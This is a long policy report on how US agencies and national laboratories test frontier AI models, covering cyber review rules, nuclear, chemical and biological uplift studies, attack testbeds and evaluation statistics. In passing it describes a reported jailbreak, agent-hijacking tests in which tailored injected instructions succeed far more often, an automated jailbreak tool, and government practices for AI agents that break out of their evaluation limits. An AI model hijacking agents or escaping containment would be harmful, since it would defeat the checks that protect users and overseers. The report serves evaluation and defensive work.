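The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered access for three days would still be within the order's wording. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut because companies could run the review alongside their other preparations for release. He added that government lawyers read the limit as calendar days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The period ends when trusted partners get the model,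 and the public may have to wait longer.

A developer can refuse access, but it can't opt out of being designated (Breaking Defense, 2026). In practice, refusing access before release would make designation difficult, because the NSA can hardly run its benchmark on a model it doesn't have. Once the model is on sale, the NSA could test it without the developer's help.

The order is also much narrower than CAISI's agreements. It would not cover a model that gave excellent help with nerve agents but was mediocre at hacking. This limits what the national laboratories could contribute, because much of their expertise concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Section 3 names neither the laboratories nor the Energy Department, although it allows coordination with other agencies.

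| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | CAISI | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA director designating models |
| Subject | National security risks in general | Cyber capabilities |
| Access | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Laboratories | Ten joined through TRAINS | None named |

### What the agencies have put in place

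The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, but wouldn't describe it or say when it would start, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covered.

Most of what is known about the process comes from people briefed at the White House on August 4. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, they described a framework that covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either phrase. The models would be kept in high-security storage, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who had used them. This sounds more like giving the government a copy of the model than connecting it to the developer's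 servers, though the report leaves this unclear. Officials from several offices would carry out the review.

The companies don't know much more. They had seen a draft and sent back changes, but at the August meeting officials didn't let them scan or photograph the final text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that some were relying on memory, and that sources still didn't know how a company should approach the government or who would review its model. CAISI was still industry's main contact for testing, but the order put three other agencies in charge of the framework.

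The NSA has been more open about what it wants. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that "we want access to all the models" and that the agency was in extensive talks with leading developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that he didn't say which companies were taking part. His remarks show that the agency was preparing to test, but not that any model had gone through the new process.

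CAISI, which had been renamed CAISSI by October, has published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for developers whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) break out of the limits set for them during training or evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices draw partly on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests. They include confirming that an incident is contained before an agent resumes work, and notifying the government.

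The Energy Department gained a role through National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed three days after the order. The memorandum directs the energy secretary, along with defense and intelligence officials, to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include joint testing. The laboratories would be an obvious place to do it, but the work would mainly concern whether outsiders can steal or attack a model, rather than what the model can do.

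### Who decides on release

On paper the developer does, under both CAISI's agreements and the executive order. Two cases in June 2026 make this less certain.

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The government wanted to keep foreigners from using them after a reported *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. The shutdown also cut off the British government's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models. By June 24 the government's order faced a court challenge, The Next Web (2026) reported.

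Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public, saying the government had requested this. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime" in remarks to Semafor.

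The administration can fairly reply that export controls are a separate power, that the dispute with Anthropic arose from a particular jailbreak, and that OpenAI agreed to the limited launch. Any formal preclearance system would need a basis in statute, as Just Security argues, and the order claims none. Still, the next developer will have noticed what happened to Anthropic and may feel obliged to comply with a government request.

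The export controls give companies a stronger reason to take part in testing, because refusing looks risky, but also a reason to be less candid, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed them. An engineer who finds a worrying ability in her company's model might once have mentioned it to CAISI's testers, but now the company's lawyers may want to review her email first.

### Where the route can break

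A model most obviously fails to reach government testers when its developer declines to take part or is never invited. Industry sources told Semafor that firms that missed the August briefing may stay away because they know too little about the framework, and companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out anyway. The framework also excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, although officials told companies that they were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Testers can examine an open-weight model without permission once it is released, but by then a warning comes too late to stop people from copying it.

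A developer can also take part but supply a weaker version than the one it releases, even without intending to deceive. A company might send a model in early March, keep training it until April and release a version noticeably better at hacking. At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to their final form as possible, which reduces the problem but leaves less time to fix anything the testers find. CAISI's agreements also let it repeat the same tests after release to see whether the scores have jumped, which is a partial remedy.

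Time and computing power are harder to separate. If a test gives a model eight hours to break into a practice computer network, running it 50 times on each of 20 networks would take 8,000 hours, or about 11 months with a single copy of the model. Running 20 copies at once would cut that to 17 days, which fits within the order's 30 days but leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks, and that the order relies on existing appropriations without making clear what resources the benchmark will have.

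CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). At two evaluations a month, it could spend roughly $400,000 on each if it did nothing else. A tester that can't afford the hardware to run a model's weights has to use the developer's interface, and so depends on the developer for the computers as well as the model. The national laboratories have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and could reduce that dependence, but the Energy Department would have to take computing time away from its own research.

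## Laboratory tests for nuclear, chemical and biological risks

An AI company has difficulty checking whether its model's answer about a warhead is correct. Nuclear weapons information is Restricted Data, which the law classifies from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. An engineer at the company could ask the model for a design, but she would have no real design to compare it with, and if the answer were correct, she might have no right to keep it. A weapons physicist at Los Alamos can recognize a correct answer and is allowed to discuss it with colleagues. Anthropic, which has had its models tested this way, says a private company struggles to evaluate these risks alone because the information is sensitive.

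The argument for using the national laboratories is weaker in biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a study by Los Alamos staff, points out that biological threats require only common equipment and materials, and that a novice's main obstacle is usually skill. Little of that skill is secret, so universities and nonprofits can test for it too. The national laboratories still have useful resources, such as working biology laboratories, ethics boards and scientists with security clearances. Chemistry probably falls between the nuclear and biological cases.

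### How to measure uplift

A weapons-related test starts with a threat scenario, which describes an attacker, what she already has and what she wants to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds to this scenario the bottleneck that the model removes and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. These details matter because a model that saves a trained chemist two weeks may be useless to someone with no laboratory training.

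The testers then write questions or tasks to fit the scenario. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so practical tests use a harmless task that requires similar skills. Experts grade the results, ideally without knowing which volunteers had access to the model, or an instrument checks whether a volunteer made the right substance.

To measure uplift, testers usually assign volunteers at random to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. Even with 200 volunteers, this result is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 22. If the task were so easy that 90 people succeeded without the model, the test could hardly detect any uplift.

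A model's measured uplift also depends on what it is compared with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developer, calls Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial" relative to open-weight models. Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed with the internet, 30 percent with an open-weight model and 32 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is then 22 percentage points over the internet but only 2 over the open-weight model. The smaller figure is a fair measure of what one more release would change, since an attacker could use the open-weight model anyway. But if each developer compares its model only with the latest open-weight one, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any single test showing it.

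### Nuclear red teaming with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its testers looked for ways to misuse the model, including for weapons development. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

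After a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than, say, nuclear power or medicine. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to use it. Anthropic used the list to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. The company announced the classifier in August 2025 as joint work with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories, but didn't name the laboratories or describe what each had done.

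NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples that NNSA supplied. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

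The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These are Anthropic's own figures, from testing it called preliminary. Since every error was a missed weapons query, the percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. In a set of 300, that would be only about 80 harmless prompts and about 220 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed about 11.

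Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. Even if they had been a random sample of real conversations, zero false alarms would be consistent with a false alarm rate of almost 4 percent. A much lower rate could still cause trouble. If people had 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics and 20 concerning ones, a classifier with a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag 1,000 of the harmless conversations and about 19 of the concerning ones. Only about one flag in 50 would be correct.

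The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. It flagged conversations that discussed nuclear weapons only in connection with events in the Middle East. A second program, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fair blind test, although their prompts were deliberately concerning and an attacker might word things more carefully.

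NNSA's involvement makes the labels more credible than if Anthropic had checked its own work. But NNSA also wrote the list the classifier was based on and supplied the examples the test was based on. If the list left out a kind of dangerous question, the test probably did too. A stronger test would use new prompts from weapons scientists who hadn't worked on the list or the examples.

The classifier's error rates also don't show how much Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because they measure a safeguard around the model. Anthropic didn't publish the red team's findings about the model itself when it announced the classifier, so outsiders can judge the classifier a little but have to take the more important findings on trust.

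### Los Alamos and OpenAI

The Los Alamos biology study is much easier to check, because the researchers published its design and the result for each participant. In 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to test how much GPT-4o, a model that handles images and speech as well as text, could help experts and novices with safe laboratory tasks. The published study was smaller, used a later model, o1, and had no expert participants.

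Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory biology experience and randomly split them into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, but only one had access to o1. Each person had to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days and served as a harmless stand-in for work of more concern. Participants worked separately, under observation, and had up to two attempts. The researchers then tested samples from those who had finished, using an instrument that identifies proteins.

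| Result | With o1 and the internet | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The o1 group did better on all three measures, but by no more than two people. Four of the ten participants finished on the first attempt, three of them in the o1 group. If o1 had made no difference, at least three of the four would still have been in that group about 26 percent of the time by chance. The researchers call the study a pilot and acknowledge that it was too small for statistically significant results.

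Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the study partly measured what people can do with a biologist's help. This probably helped the internet group more, since more of its members failed at first. If so, it hid some of o1's effect. The task was also too easy to separate the groups well. The researchers suggest making future tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabeled samples.

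The researchers' observations may be more useful than the scores. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech, volunteers got instructions from the model to press a red button on machines that had none. Most volunteers found the video and speech distracting and went back to text. The o1 model seemed to avoid the red-button error, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers suggest that developers might hinder misuse by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, though this would also frustrate many students.

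Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a July news item, made a stronger claim than the paper that followed in December. It reported that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", while the paper found the results only "consistent with" uplift. The laboratory funded the study through its own research program, and OpenAI supplied the models and technical help. Nothing in either account suggests that OpenAI influenced the findings, and overstating the danger would hardly have served the company's interests. More likely, a press office simplified a complicated result. Even so, an official who read only the news item would have thought the evidence for uplift was stronger than it was.

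### Is a larger trial worth the trouble?

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people make mistakes and how the model changes their behavior.

They do want larger groups. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the number of people with access to the model should be about one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up, that means 100 people. The rule is odd, because the number needed to observe a success depends on how often the model's help works, which may have little to do with persistence. If it works for one person in 100, a group of 100 has only about a 63 percent chance of producing at least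 one success.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a larger, privately run trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half had only the internet, and half also had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that were current in mid-2025. The models gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure, which was completing all the core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. However, the group with models did better on 16 of 17 smaller parts of the work, which suggests some benefit.

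Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, reviewed the trial's transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. The disappointing result therefore came partly from the models of the time, rather than entirely from novices lacking practical know-how that a chatbot can't easily supply. The finding also supports the Los Alamos researchers' case for detailed records, since a table of successes and failures wouldn't have revealed the bad advice. Only another trial could show whether better advice would lead more people to finish the work.

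Uplift looks much larger when people work entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95 percent range of 2.63 to 6.87. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of four sets of tasks. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices apparently lowered the models' performance. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

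The ratio should be interpreted with care because a rise from 5 to 21 percent and a rise from 20 to 83 percent would both produce it. A correct answer on a screen also doesn't guarantee a working experiment. Still, these results make it hard to treat the weak laboratory results as generally reassuring. An attacker who mainly needs help with planning or design could get much more from a model than one who needs help with hands-on laboratory work.

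### DualChem

For chemistry, the government turned to a company, Scale AI, which signed a CRADA with the US AI Safety Institute (as CAISI was then called) in February 2025 and released its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Sehwag (2026), who led the research at Scale, writes in *Introducing DualChem* that government experts and the center also advised on the benchmark's scope and on how to categorize its questions.

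DualChem's 600 questions cover subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas these questions could come from an honest chemist or a dangerous one. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them. This makes the scores a more trustworthy measure of ability, but it also makes the questions' quality harder for outsiders to check.

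The roughly 30 models generally scored about 50 percent, and the best scored 67 percent, which shows that current models know a fair amount of sensitive chemistry but often get it wrong. The scores don't measure how many people could carry out a dangerous procedure with a model's help. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a model gets each one right 67 percent of the time. If one mistake ruins the work and mistakes are independent, all ten steps will be right less than 2 percent of the time. Neither assumption is very realistic. A competent chemist would notice some of the mistakes and look up the answers elsewhere, and might need help with only one step.

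The scores also need a human comparison. A model's score of 50 percent would be more worrying if novices with a search engine could answer only 5 percent of the questions than if they could answer half, in which case the model might add little except speed. The Beam report similarly warns that higher accuracy on an older chemistry benchmark doesn't by itself demonstrate a practical ability to make chemical weapons. The models it covers scored from 58.6 to 78.2 percent on that benchmark, where random guessing would score 25 percent. Developers have an obvious interest in playing down high scores, but Beam itself scored only 62.4 percent.

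DualChem is more informative about models' judgment. Their ratings of how serious a question's possible misuse was often differed from experts' ratings. The models answered most of the questions they had marked as risky, which isn't alarming in itself, since a model that refused every question with a possible harmful use would be useless to chemists. But Sehwag's team expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and found no such pattern. This is a weakness in the models' safeguards, whatever their chemistry scores mean.

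Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many biology tasks no longer show what newer models can do that older ones couldn't. The recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk. SecureBio encountered part of this problem when it tested an unreleased model with the developer's biological filters switched off. The model outscored every human expert on the knowledge tests, but the results were less conclusive on tests that required it to carry out work on a computer.

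### CAISSI's draft guidance

On November 24, 2026, CAISSI published draft guidance on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it is taking comments until February 22, 2027. Until the guidance is final, the criteria from CSIS and Los Alamos are a reasonable way to judge existing studies. CSIS wants testers to measure how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. The Los Alamos researchers want tasks that are safe, hard to complete without the model, representative of the threat, divided into separate stages, and objectively measurable.

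By these criteria, the Los Alamos pilot is sound on safety and measurement but weak on representing the threat. The researchers were concerned with a person working more or less alone, yet their participants had an equipped laboratory, materials chosen for the job and access to an expert. Active Site's trial is the best evidence on physical work, although the models it tested are now old. DualChem's accuracy scores and the nuclear classifier's error rates don't measure uplift in people. This isn't a flaw in the classifier, which Anthropic built to detect misuse.

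The better designs are also the slowest. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that a practical study takes weeks to months, and they don't think anyone could run one for every new model. Such a study would rarely fit into the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for its cyber reviews, so an agency that wanted results before release would have to rely mostly on benchmarks and red teaming.

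One proposal is to run one or more large studies, perhaps through a consortium, to find out exactly where models help people, and then turn those points into a benchmark that testers can run on each new model. The national laboratories would be good candidates for this work because they have the facilities and their sponsors can fund it for years. The benchmark would still need checking against new volunteers from time to time. One based on the mid-2025 trial would give a lot of weight to mistakes that the models in that trial made but some 2026 models no longer make.

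## Laboratory testbeds for attacks on AI models

Besides running weapons-related tests, which measure how much a model could help an attacker, the Energy Department's laboratories study how the models themselves could be attacked. They do so because power companies now use AI to plan and run parts of the grid.

Suppose a utility uses a model to forecast a city's electricity demand for the next day. Kegelmeyer (2023) sorts attacks on such models by what the attacker does. An attacker can *subvert* the model by corrupting its training data, so that it underestimates demand on very hot days. An attacker can also *evade* the model by altering the data it receives in use, such as a few weather readings, or make it *reveal* private information, such as whether a certain factory's power records were in its training data.

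### What a testbed adds to a single evaluation

A *testbed* is a standing facility with the computers, data and tools to run repeatable tests. Its staff can use the same attacks, data and scoring for every model, which makes the results easier to compare. Any competent team can attack one model and count the failures, but different teams may run different tests. If one vendor's engineers tried 50 old attacks on their product and another's tried 500 new ones, the second product would probably look worse even if it were more secure.

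NIST's cybersecurity center built an early testbed called Dioptra. Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021) designed it in modules, so that a researcher can swap in a different dataset, model, attack or defense without changing the rest. The version NIST released in July 2024 also records every element of an experiment, which lets others repeat and check it, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*.

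The number of tries has to match too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, in which the first succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests and the second on 31 percent. The testers had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request for the first method, but had generated only one response per request for the second. If each try has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 percent. The first method may have owed much of its lead to the extra tries.

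### Mjölnir

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed on April 14, 2026, with the project's sponsor, the Department of Energy's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). Users upload models that support energy operations, planning or grid management and run attacks on them. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) lists the intended users as utilities, grid operators, vendors, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations". The department doesn't explain what makes an organization qualified.

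It describes the attacks only by their aims, which are to manipulate a model's behavior or extract private information from it. These roughly correspond to evading and revealing. It is unclear whether Mjölnir also tests for corrupted training data. Such testing would be harder with an uploaded model because the damage happens before the upload.

The results cover how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something has failed or an attacker has got in. Users see these results, and the department promises "apples-to-apples comparisons" that show which models are most robust and by how much. The department hasn't announced whether CESER or other users also see the results, and it hasn't published any scores or a rule for publishing them.

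Keeping results private makes sense because a public list of ways to fool a grid model would help attackers, and a vendor may test more frankly if a bad score stays confidential. But a vendor could also show customers only its good scores. It could rerun the same attacks and patch each failure until its model resists those attacks but few others. NIST tries to prevent a similar problem in an evaluation program it announced in July 2026. It withholds the test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

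Livermore is a more credible tester than a vendor, since an FFRDC may not use its access to compete with private firms. CESER might prefer reassuring results, because it presents Mjölnir as part of the administration's effort to bring AI into the grid, including the Genesis Mission. But its job is to protect the energy sector from cyberattacks, and alarming results would strengthen its case for a larger budget.

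### When is a margin large enough?

Suppose a utility runs 200 attacks on each of two forecasting models. Model A fails 12 times (6 percent) and model B fails 20 times (10 percent). The gap is 4 percentage points, and a vendor might simply advertise A as the more robust model.

The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one set of 200 attacks to another, is:

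√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

The margin for a 95 percent interval is conventionally 1.96 times the standard error, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) follows this convention. The interval here is 4 plus or minus 5.3, or roughly minus 1 to plus 9. It includes zero, so the test hasn't established that A is more robust. With the same failure rates, the utility would need about 350 attacks on each model for the interval to exclude zero, and about 720 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

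A clearly did better on these 200 attacks, but the interval matters because the utility also cares about attacks it didn't run. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and performance more widely.

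A testbed can often get more out of the same number of attacks. The calculation above treats the two sets of 200 attacks as unrelated, but a testbed can run the same 200 on both models and compare the results attack by attack. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the resulting gain in precision "free", and its size depends on how far the models fail on the same attacks:

| A's 12 failures that B shares | 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points |
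|---|---|
| None | −1.5 to 9.5 |
| 4 | −0.8 to 8.8 |
| All 12 | 1.3 to 6.7 |

In the last row, the only attacks with different results on the two models are eight that beat B but not A. If the models were equally robust, all eight would beat the same model less than 1 percent of the time, so the utility could reasonably rank A first. The utility can't tell from the totals of 12 and 20 which row applies, so it needs the result of each attack on each model.

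A test provides less evidence when its attacks are similar. If the 200 attacks are 20 wordings of each of ten ideas, and a model that falls for one wording usually falls for the rest, the test provides closer to ten attacks' worth of evidence than 200. Testing many models also makes it more likely that some will appear to differ by chance. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally robust, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 95 percent level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six language models on 1,497 shared questions and concludes that a ranking needs an analysis that accounts for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

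Running more attacks won't correct errors in scoring. Suppose both models really failed 12 times, but the program that scores the responses wrongly counted eight of B's 188 safe responses as failures. B's total would again be 20. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems and the scorer is right 80 percent of the time on both. The measured success rates can still be 46 and 60 percent, because the scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. They recommend checking the scorer's accuracy separately for every model. These checks matter most for language models. A laboratory can score an attack on a demand forecast by measuring how far the forecast moved, although someone still has to decide how large an error counts as a failure.

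### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Running the same attacks on every model makes the comparison fair, but a real attacker can study one model and design attacks for it. CAISI measured the difference this makes when it tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, so a testbed that used only those attacks would have given it a good score. But NIST reports that the upgraded model did far worse against new attacks made specifically for it. The attack success rate rose from 11 to 81 percent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

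Oak Ridge National Laboratory has built a tool for attacks that adapt. Its Center for AI Security Research, which the laboratory announced in 2023, works with agencies such as the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to FORNL (2023). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* explains how the tool, Photon, works:

1. It tries attacks from the published scientific literature on a model.
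2. It refines the ones that work, while continuing to look for new weaknesses.
3. Its attacking programs share what they find, so that all of them can use the most effective methods.
4. It stops when the model's performance no longer gets any worse.

Photon can run 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer, a rate that would get through the utility's 400 attacks in 24 seconds. Photon kept 1,920 graphics processors busy more than 95 percent of the time. Oak Ridge gives no success rates against named models, and it doesn't compare the weaknesses Photon finds with those that skilled people find.

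Adaptive attacks also make models harder to compare, since each model faces different ones. A laboratory could give every model the same starting attacks and the same computing time. Even then, counting which models broke might reveal very little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that if an attack method works 90 percent of the time on both safe and unsafe models, its results can't be used to distinguish them. If it worked 90 percent of the time on unsafe models and 10 percent on safe ones, a single failed attack would be about as informative as 4,400 clean results from a fixed benchmark for a rare harm. If Photon eventually broke every model, Oak Ridge could still rank them by how many attempts Photon needed.

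A perfect score warrants the same caution. Kaur calculates that a model that fails 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 independent tests without a failure. For a model that fails once in 10,000 times, it takes about 30,000 tests to bring the chance that low. Photon could run that many prompts in half an hour, but they wouldn't all be independent tests because many would be variants of each other. Kaur works for the research arm of a company that sells security for software interfaces, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

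Oak Ridge also has an interactive workbench, Lantern, for people who aren't experts in attacking AI. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) wanted these users to be able to design one-off attacks for real-world scenarios, because existing tools mostly measured performance over whole datasets. Lantern could help a plant manager see that a particular camera is easy to fool, but it wouldn't help her choose between two vendors.

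### From a model to a working system

As with the model that sorts benefit claims, testing the models alone can't show which product is safer to install. Model B might be safer if a dispatcher checks its forecasts while model A's forecasts start and stop power stations automatically.

The Energy Department made much the same argument three months after launching Mjölnir. Its *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that running different language models through a fixed set of challenges changes only one of several things that affect performance. The others include the system's instructions, tools and surroundings. CESER and Livermore developed an extension called Stormbreaker, which lets users change these one at a time and measure the effect. For example, a utility could test an agent with read-only access to grid data, then test it again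 with access to the switches. Stormbreaker can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

Sandia National Laboratories plans to put AI inside emulated energy systems and simulate attacks on them in a project called STAISYS. Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* includes a plan for statistical evaluations that measure the damage from each kind of attack and the uncertainty. That would be more useful to a utility than a failure rate, because it could show whether a bad forecast causes a blackout or only a minor inconvenience for a dispatcher. Sandia has announced the project's goals but no findings.

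Several other national laboratories do related work that wouldn't help a buyer compare models' resistance to attack. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes AI testbeds at seven laboratories. These are mainly computers for trying out new chips and software, though researchers also use them for red teaming. Argonne's AI Testbed, for instance, is a collection of specialized AI computers (Nuclear News, *Making AI fit for purpose*, 2024). Pacific Northwest researchers use Claude to reconstruct cyberattacks and test defenses against them (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026). Los Alamos researchers have proposed a way to detect attacks on models that handle both text and images, which is a defense that a testbed could evaluate (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *New approach detects adversarial attacks in multimodal AI systems*, 2025).

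### Closed models and buying decisions

Mjölnir requires the model to be uploaded, which works for a utility that trained its own model or downloaded an open-weight one. A utility that pays for a closed model, such as Claude, can't upload it because the developer keeps the weights. The developer could upload the model, but it would have to trust the laboratory with its most valuable property. Stormbreaker might avoid this problem by sending its tests through the developer's ordinary interface, although the department hasn't said whether it does. The developer could then change the model between tests, so earlier comparisons might no longer hold.

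No utility, vendor or agency is publicly known to have bought, rejected or deployed a model because of a result from any of these testbeds. Neither the department nor FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* named any users when Mjölnir opened. ExecutiveGov's later article, *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*, reported no results. Utilities may have used Mjölnir privately, since a company that rejects a product over a security flaw has little reason to announce it. A utility could make a test on Mjölnir a condition of its next contract. It would then need to ask the vendor for the result of every attack and the number of times the vendor had already run the test.

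## How MITRE and other nonprofit centers assess AI systems

A utility that has compared two models on a testbed still has to decide whether the better one is good enough to use. MITRE's *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for making such decisions. It uses "assurance" to mean the process of finding, assessing and managing a system's risks, from early design until the system goes out of use. The process also covers whether the system does its job, because a harmless system can still fail by wasting people's time.

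The process has four steps: discover what needs assuring, characterize and rank the risks, evaluate them, and manage them. The team records its work in an *assurance plan*, which it updates while the system is in use. Suppose, for example, that an agency buys an assistant that summarizes disability claims. A typical file has 80 pages, and a clerk who now reads all of them would get a one-page summary before deciding whether to pay.

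### Working through a claims assistant

The agency first writes a plan that states what the assistant is for, who will use it, whom it will affect and how it could foreseeably be misused. For example, the official purpose might be to help clerks find information in a file, but a clerk with 60 claims to finish by Friday may read only the summary. The plan also lists who will run each test and who must approve the result.

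Next comes what could go wrong. Robbins and colleagues leave the choice of method open. One option is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Crombie (2025), in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, tries out on software that processes language and images. Crombie's work comes from the Aerospace Corporation, another nonprofit that runs an FFRDC. The method starts with a loss and works back to its causes:

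1. The loss is that an eligible claimant doesn't get paid.
2. The people and machines that control the outcome are the assistant, the clerk and the appeals office.
3. The unsafe action is that the clerk rejects a claim because the summary leaves out a decisive medical finding.
4. The possible causes include a handwritten page that the model can't read, two patients' records in one file, and a clerk who has stopped opening files.

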